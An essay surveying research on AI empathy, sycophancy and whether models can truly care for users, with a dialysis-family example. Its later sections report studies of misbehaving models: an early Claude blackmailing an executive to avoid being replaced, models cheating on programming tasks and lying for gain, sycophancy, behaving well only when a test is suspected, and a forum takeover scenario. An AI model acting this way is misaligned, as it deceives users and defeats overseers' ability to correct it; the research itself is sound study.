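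In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion called Day for about a month. Day's instructions told it to be a curious friend and did not mention values. Afterwards, a language model used the conversations to predict each person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. About 30 per cent of the predictions were exactly right, and 64 per cent were within one point on a six-point scale. Participants then examined the predictions and the model's reasons for them.

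By the end, 13 of the 20 participants (65 per cent) accepted that AI can understand human values, but only 7 (35 per cent) thought that it can have them. The sample was small and had an average age of 23, so these figures are weak evidence about the public. They do show that people can accept that a machine understands their values without believing that it shares them.

Some of the model's mistakes were easy to spot, such as inferring that one man did not care about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. Others were more persuasive. Another man had said on the questionnaire that national security mattered to him, but the model concluded that he did not care about it because he had never discussed it with Day. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true," after the model's fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer.

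Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses caring, understanding language to steer people or extract information from them. The dialysis company's assistant would be doing this if, to sell more sessions, it accurately reminded the mother how much her faith matters to her. The researchers observed no such manipulation, and their own chatbot had no hidden aim. They suggest separating supportive language from suggestions about what to do, and letting users see the evidence behind any claim about their values.

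### When what people want is a poor guide

If pleasing people can harm them, a developer might try to make a model pursue their welfare directly. This raises the technical problem of measuring welfare and the question of who may decide that someone's preferences are mistaken.

Some preferences depend on false information. The philosopher John Stuart Mill described a man about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Mill thought that if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should tell him so and let him choose. The patient who drinks herbal tea wants healthy kidneys, so correcting her serves an aim she already has.

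Serving people's welfare is harder when their preferences have adapted to hardship. Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been deprived often learn to want little, so satisfying their preferences may leave them badly off. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. The widows were unlikely to have been so much healthier. An assistant that simply fulfilled requests would give the least help to people who had learned to ask for little.

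But outsiders can be too quick to dismiss such preferences. The philosopher Serene Khader points out that people who accept bad conditions may be making a reasonable choice among poor options. A woman who gives her sons the best food may know exactly what she is giving up and still need their support in old age. Khader thinks outsiders who suspect an adapted preference should discuss it with the person instead of assuming she cannot judge for herself.

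Overriding someone's choice for her own good is paternalism. It takes away her authority over her own life, and whoever overrides her may be wrong about what is good for her. This error is more likely when her values come from another culture, because an outsider can easily mistake an unfamiliar commitment for a sign of damage. In the dialysis case, the daughter might say that a strict upbringing taught her mother to accept suffering, and the son might say that a secular society taught his sister to value comfort too highly. Either could be right, and the mother's behaviour would not be enough to tell.

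A model's mistakes about this might also be biased in one direction. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the predictions tended to overestimate how much participants valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. With only twenty young participants, the study is too small to show how common this bias is. But if an assistant with the same bias decided what the mother "really" wanted, it would probably underestimate how much her faith matters to her.

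An assistant can avoid sycophancy without overriding anyone. It can tell the son that his mother may feel like a burden, or tell the mother that her depression may be treatable, and leave the decision to her. To do this, it must be honest about what is known, but it does not need a complete theory of what makes her life go well.

### Going beyond preferences

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most left "values" undefined and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

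Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both the idea that preferences adequately represent human values and the idea that rational people simply try to satisfy their preferences, so they propose that an assistant instead follow standards negotiated for its role. A good doctor does not prescribe whatever a patient requests, but also does not treat her against her will. An assistant with similar standards would correct the mistake about herbal tea even if the patient would rate it lower for doing so.

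A negotiated standard gives a developer a reason to resist bad ratings without claiming to know each user's true welfare. But the negotiation can also misjudge people's welfare. A standard that hospitals and technology companies find acceptable may reflect their interests more than a dying patient's, and people who have adapted to hardship may ask for too little in a negotiation too.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI systems that actively support human flourishing while remaining safe. It argues that satisfying people's preferences can work against their deeper aims, because users may prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to real understanding.

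They describe four families of theories about what makes a life go well, and would draw on all of them. One familiar family is based on pleasure and another on satisfied desires. Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. For the mother, these might include more time with her children. Perfectionist theories value virtue and the exercise of human capacities, which might include keeping faith under hardship.

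Laukkonen and colleagues hope these goods will often reinforce one another, but give no rule for resolving conflicts between them. They propose to avoid paternalism through consent. Users and communities should decide what a system pursues, and a user could authorise it to hold her to her long-term goals. For example, someone who knows she avoids conflict could ask an assistant to tell her when she is in the wrong.

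But consent may not prevent sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A defender of consent can reply that a choice after three short exchanges is not a considered one, and that people might choose differently if they knew what each model was doing, though nobody has yet shown that they would.

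### What developers say they want

Developers' published aims include both warmth and welfare. According to the study of warm models, OpenAI has said it wants its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic has said it wants a "warm relationship" with users.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic or dishonest. It should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance when this does not serve them. People should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it improves their lives and not because they feel compelled to. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help them find other sources.

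The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. This test respects people's own judgement more than a fixed rule about healthy use would. But Claude usually has to guess what a person would endorse, and may guess wrong.

Much of the evidence shows models behaving contrary to these aims. The 11 models that the *Science* study found sycophantic included models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their inclination to seek relationships with users rose by almost 1 point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was closer to the version that produced the most attachment in their trial than to the most formal version. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting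 your relationships* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that some versions of GPT-4o were "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI withdrew one such update.

Most of this evidence concerns models released before Anthropic published the constitution, so it cannot show whether the document has changed Claude's behaviour. However, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic analysis of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophancy most often in relationship advice. The dialysis family needs similar advice. A user's approval is least reliable as a guide in such cases, because the assistant hears only one side and the absent relative cannot rate the answer.

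Developers could test more directly whether they are meeting their aims by following users for months and measuring their relationships, health and decisions as well as their satisfaction. They could also ask users later whether they still thought the advice was good. The answers would need careful interpretation, since users who had become attached to a chatbot might defend it, and users who had learned to expect little might be grateful for poor advice.

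## Telling concern from its imitation

Suppose a man's mother wants to stop dialysis, and an assistant writes to him, "I'm so sorry, this must be agonising." An assistant that cared about him would probably write that, but so would one that had only learned what caring people write. If each would write it nine times in ten, then by Bayes' rule the message doesn't change the odds that the assistant cares. An observation is evidence of concern only if it is more likely with a system that cares than with one that imitates caring.

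### What people's ratings measure

Most research on this subject asks people how empathetic a reply seems, and AI usually does well. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments in which 556 people compared replies to someone else's experience. Participants rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and they still rated AI above human writers when they knew who had written each reply.

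Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, also let people choose. In their first two studies, participants imagined 20 distressing situations, such as learning that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. The third study used 16 situations, half of them happy. In the fourth, participants described six experiences of their own, chose a human or an AI to reply to each, and later received one or two replies.

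| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Selected writers, some of them crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults online | Strangers online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

People choose human empathy more often but rate AI's more highly, a pattern Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox". Participants rated empathy in every study, and in the first they also rated comfort and connection. In the first two studies, the source of a reply explained about a fifth of the remaining variation in each person's ratings.

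Both halves of the paradox are fairly modest. Between 11 and 26 per cent of participants chose AI most of the time. In the first two studies, AI had a large lead over five students who had each written 40 replies to imaginary people. That lead shrank when the human replies were better. None of the human writers knew the person they were writing to. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that people may accept clumsier words from a close friend because the friend knows them. He adds that people who often use AI were no more willing than others to choose it for empathy.

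Other experiments keep the words the same and change only what readers believe about the writer. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received replies to their own emotional situations. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, mainly when the replies emphasised shared feeling and care. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found a similar effect. Participants rated medical advice 0.27 standard deviations lower when it was attributed to AI than when it was attributed to a human, and 0.26 lower when it was attributed to a human working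 with AI.

The label does not always matter this much. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, and varied the label independently of who had written the advice. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect. In the second, with 500 people and more prominent labels, an AI label lowered the advice's overall rating from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and the rating of how much the author seemed to share the person's feelings from 3.41 to 3.08. The author also seemed less motivated to help, but this difference narrowly missed the study's strict threshold for significance. The label may have mattered less than in Rubin's study because these readers were judging advice to someone else, whereas Rubin's participants were reading replies about their own lives.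 Festor and colleagues had also picked the texts that sounded most human.

One of their questions asked readers whether the author seemed "motivated to engage empathetically" with the person. In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 4.28 and the human advice 3.93, although readers could judge only from the text and the label. In Rubin's studies, AI had written the replies under both labels, so its motives, if it had any, could not explain why the ratings differed. Ratings measure how a message seems to a reader with certain beliefs about its source. A dialysis company's assistant could therefore earn the highest scores while persuading a patient to buy sessions she does not need.

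### Does concern require feeling or sacrifice?

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that machines cannot empathise because they do not feel anything. If empathy means coming to share another's feeling, and machines feel nothing, her conclusion follows by definition. Festor and colleagues see support for a similar argument in their results, because readers rated GPT-4 above people on understanding and motivation but not on sharing the person's feelings. But readers' impressions can't show what a machine feels, and these readers rated GPT-4 about as highly as people on sharing feelings.

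Empathic concern is harder to rule out in a machine, because it does not require a shared feeling. A sceptic can reply that nothing can really want a patient to do well unless some things feel good or bad to it. On a functional view, a system has concern if it keeps helping people as circumstances change and gives up other aims to do so, whatever it feels. This view seems sufficient for judging whether a patient is safe with a machine, since such help protects her whether or not the machine feels anything. It is not sufficient for a patient who is comforted only by the thought that someone feels for her, because she would be mistaken if the machine felt nothing.

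The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked with Rubin on the label studies, argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that people value human empathy because it is demanding and limited. When a friend gives up a night's sleep to sit with someone, that is evidence that she cares, because an indifferent acquaintance would rarely do it. An AI system can, without emotional effort, console everyone who asks, so its consolation does not show that any one of them matters to it. Perry was still making this case in 2026, when she told an audience that "empathy is hard work" (The Justice, *Psychology department colloquium*, 2026).

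Wenger and colleagues found partial support for this. The more effort a reply seemed to have taken, the more empathetic people found it. In their second study, each extra point of apparent effort on a five-point scale went with 1.00 more points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 more for AI replies. But in all four studies, people thought the AI had put in more effort than the human writers, so a machine can give the impression of effort without giving anything up. People may have answered as though the AI were a person, or taken a long, careful reply as a sign of work.

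In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (*Frontiers in Psychology*, 2024), a reply to Perry, Tagesson and Stenseke argue that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of it. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doubts it, and therapy can help people who distrust therapists. They also expect attitudes to change. In one experiment they describe, researchers told some participants that an AI system had a caring motive and told others that it had a manipulative motive or none. The first group found it more empathetic. This shows that attitudes can shift, but also how easily an unverified claim about motive can change people's impressions.

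Tagesson and Stenseke reply to the objection about sacrifice by citing the study in which people who believed that empathy is unlimited were more willing to hug strangers from another group. They doubt that the strangers would have valued the hugs less had they known about this belief. That seems right, but the huggers still gave their time and put up with some awkwardness, so the example does not show that empathy would mean as much if it required no sacrifice. They also suggest that an AI system could treat one person as more important than any other, as a friend does. A company could sell that experience to millions of people at once, and a system that really had such a preference would be less fair to everyone else.

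*In praise of empathic AI* starts from recipients' desire to feel understood and cared for. By that measure, a good imitation may be worth nearly as much as real concern, especially to someone alone at three in the morning. Wenger similarly says in the Penn State interview that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. But feeling cared for does little to protect people from a system with other aims, so anyone who relies on a machine also needs evidence about its conduct.

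### Questionnaires and costly choices

*Evaluating AI Alignment Using Adapted Clinical Empathy Assessments* (Feilbach) proposes adapting a clinical test for use on language models. The test was designed to measure empathy and identify antisocial tendencies in people, and Feilbach describes it as a repeatable baseline that can be used at scale. A standard test would at least let researchers compare models. But such a test assumes that the answers reflect something stable about whoever gives them, and a model may only be imitating the many texts it has read about what a compassionate person would say.

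Choices that cost the model something are more informative. In the simple formula that gives another's outcome the weight λ, suppose that helping costs the agent c and benefits the other person by g. The agent helps only if λg > (1 − λ)c, which simplifies to:

λ > c / (c + g)

An agent that gives up 1 point so that someone else gains 9 must have a λ above 0.1. If it gives up 9 points for the same gain, its λ must be above 0.5. These thresholds hold only if the agent gets nothing else out of helping. An agent that wants approval might make the same sacrifice whenever someone is watching, so a good test has to remove that reward too.

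For example, a tester could give an assistant the goal of filling appointments at a dialysis clinic, then let it find a note suggesting that one patient needs fewer sessions. The patient is not the assistant's user, cannot rate it, and will never learn that it saw the note. Telling her doctor would make the assistant miss its target. The tester could vary how far it would miss the target and whether the clinic's managers appear to read its messages. If the assistant spoke up only when the managers appeared to be reading, its earlier helpfulness would look more like an attempt to win approval.

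Even this test would be imperfect. A language model gets no reward during a conversation anyway, so removing the patient's power to reward it changes only what the model might expect. The assistant may also speak up because its training rewarded speaking up in similar stories. Testers would need many situations unlike those in the training data.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest task to such a test in recent work. The model is told which of two messages is true and has to advise someone who does not know. In three trials, telling the truth helps the other person and the model loses little or nothing. In three others, lying benefits the model at the other person's expense. Seven ordinary models chose the truth in 80.3 per cent of the first kind of trial and lied in 34.3 per cent of the second. However, the losses existed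 only in the story, and the models only had to indicate whether to take the action described.

Recent models also often suspect they are being tested. This weakens all such results, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test.

### Models trained to be callous

A test that detects concern should give a different result after researchers deliberately remove concern from a model. Lulla and colleagues tried something close to this. They first tested 318 people for the Dark Triad of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a strategic readiness to manipulate people). Those with higher overall scores reported less concern for others and more enjoyment of others' pain, but their cognitive empathy was no lower. Participants who rated their own cognitive empathy higher tended to be more narcissistic.

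The researchers then answered every item on the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure each trait, always giving the highest-scoring answer, for instance "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement". They fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on these answers. The smallest set had only 36 items, and all three sets together had about 140. They also trained "light" versions on the opposite answers. With eight versions of each model, they had 56 fine-tuned models to test.

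After training, the models also scored higher on a different Dark Triad questionnaire that shared no items with the training sets, and their results changed on tests of empathy, moral judgement and lying. The table gives averages across the seven models. The first two columns come from an empathy questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, and a higher score in the second means less enjoyment of others' pain. The third shows how often the models endorsed harm in dilemmas where it would both break strict moral rules and fail to produce the best outcome.

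| Version | Understanding others | Not enjoying others' pain | Endorsed harm | Lied for gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.62 | 4.64 | 22.3% | 34% |
| Machiavellian | 3.63 | 2.39 | 54.0% | 48% |
| Psychopathic | 3.84 | 2.89 | 50.2% | 51% |
| Narcissistic | 4.16 | 3.17 | 40.3% | 54% |

Scores for compassion also fell. Understanding stayed the same or rose while concern declined, which resembles the usual description of human psychopathy.

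But both empathy scores come from the models' own answers about themselves. The narcissistic models' high score for understanding others may only reflect the boastfulness one would expect of a narcissistic character. To find out whether understanding survived, the researchers would have had to give the models problems with right answers, such as stories about false beliefs, before and after training. The spread is also less surprising than it seems, because the training answers endorsed manipulation and callousness, and most of the tests asked for similarly short answers about similar subjects. The fine-tuned models had also become worse at following instructions in general.

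Fine-tuning had the least effect on the task that came closest to testing whether a model would help at some sacrifice. The narcissistic models told the helpful truth in about 60 per cent of trials, down from 80, but the Machiavellian ones still did so in 74 per cent. Fine-tuning explained about 5 per cent of the variation in these answers, compared with 32 per cent for lies told for gain. Willingness to help may be harder to remove than reluctance to exploit, or three short stories may be too few to measure that willingness.

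The study also points to a problem for clinical scales such as Feilbach's. A few dozen questionnaire answers were enough to raise or lower a model's scores on a different questionnaire. A developer who wanted a reassuring empathy score could therefore train for it with little effort, and the score would be weak evidence of how the model would treat a patient.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

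Researchers can also look inside a model for something that works like concern. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotions, from "blissful" to "desperate", they had the model write short stories about a character who felt it. They averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a pattern of activity that they could measure in other conversations.

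The patterns respond to what a message means as well as its tone. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" pattern became stronger even though the user still sounded cheerful. In another test, the "loving" pattern rose just before Claude's reply to each of eight messages, including a complaint that its last answer was useless.

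The researchers then added or subtracted these patterns to see whether they affected behaviour. In one scenario, Claude is an email assistant at a company and learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" pattern raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. The researchers had to use an early version because the finished model never blackmailed anyone, as it was too aware of being in a test.

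They also gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent when they subtracted the "desperate" pattern to about 70 per cent when they added it. In one example, Claude cheated with no sign of desperation in its writing. A calm and considerate reply is therefore weak evidence about the processes that produced it.

The "loving" pattern is the most relevant to the question of concern, but across the researchers' tests, adding it made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting it made Claude harsher. In one example, a user tells Claude that their paintings predict disasters and that they are now afraid to paint. Normally, Claude politely explains how coincidences can mislead people, suggests a way to test the belief and recommends talking to someone about the anxiety. With the "loving" pattern added, it calls the paintings a "profound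 gift" and encourages the user to paint sunrises. Someone who loved the painter would presumably worry about the delusion, so the pattern seems closer to a warm manner than to a wish for the person to do well. Models fine-tuned to sound warm had a similar weakness.

Concern is also supposed to last. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and that the model uses the same patterns for Claude, the user and characters in stories. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state specific to Claude and did not find good evidence of one, although the model may recover something similar by looking back at earlier parts of a conversation. They say their results do not show that the model feels anything.

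The experiments show that changing these patterns changes what the model does, so its emotional language is not only decoration. Better evidence of concern would be an internal representation of how a person is doing that makes the model help even when the help is unwelcome. In the painter's case, strengthening this representation should make Claude more likely to question the delusion and less likely to praise it.

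### Would a caring persona last?

A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of people. Developers then train it further to select and reinforce one character, such as a warm and honest assistant. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, an essay on an online forum, accepts that this works fairly well today but predicts that it will fail in more powerful systems with more freedom. Several commenters disagreed, and their exchange is a good guide to what each side expects.

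The essayist traces human empathy to two sources. People evolved among relatives, so harm to those around them also made their own genes less likely to be passed on. People also have similar brains, so seeing a friend grieve makes them feel some of the same grief. A language model has neither source. Its training rewards it for writing what a caring character would write, so the essayist thinks its goal is best described as working out which character people want and playing it.

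To illustrate the prediction, the essayist imagines a film producer who hires an actor to follow a grieving man for a week and copy him, until no outsider can tell which of them is really grieving. A doctor then offers to cure the man's parent for $100,000, all the money he has. The man pays at once, but the offer means nothing to the actor, who was only doing a job. In the essayist's view, current chatbots are still in the week of copying, when caring requires no sacrifice. A much more powerful system might find that it could play its part better in a world without people, for instance by creating digital beings that are pleasant to talk to. Developers also train models heavily on mathematics, programming and long tasks, which could give the models drives that the caring character never had.

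In the best reply, a commenter who works on this kind of training challenges the idea that there is an actor behind the character. The commenter points out that a model trained only to predict text has no private life or goals to return to when the scene ends. It has learned to reproduce how people behave, and people in its training text do give up their savings for their parents. When one neural network learns to copy another, it normally picks up as much of the behaviour as the training implies and its capacity allows. The commenter asks why the signs of grief should carry over but not the willingness to give up savings. Character traits also tend to generalise. Models fine-tuned on insecure code have gone on to behave badly in unrelated conversations, and kindness might spread in the same way.

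The commenter also disputes the evolutionary argument. Hunter-gatherer bands had perhaps 50 to 100 members, and two random members would typically have been related by only 1 or 2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for full siblings. Most kindness within a band must therefore have had some basis other than close kinship. The essayist answers that cooperation probably began among relatives and later widened. Even if the commenter is right that concern does not need close kinship, it does not follow that imitation is enough to produce it.

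Recent experiments partly support each side. The Dark Triad study supports the view that traits spread from narrow training, but if 36 questionnaire items can make a model describe itself as callous, a caring character may not survive much further training. Sofroniew and colleagues found that human emotion concepts influence Claude's actions, as the commenter would expect. One commenter goes further and says researchers have demonstrated that Claude feels good when it helps someone, but their paper does not claim this. The essayist can point out that Claude uses the same concepts for every character it writes, much as a novelist would.

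The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could settle the matter in advance. The essayist thinks that nobody can safely test what a system would do if it could take over the world, and that no such system would be fooled by a fake chance to do so. Another commenter suggests giving agents wide freedom in an elaborate video game, and argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the caring character held up perfectly until the moment AI became able to take over. The essayist concedes that some signs would probably appear earlier, but expects them to be hidden because models will suspect they are being tested. This makes the essayist's view partly testable. If it is right, then as agents gain freedom in limited settings, their willingness to help should decline first where helping means giving something up and nobody seems to be watching.
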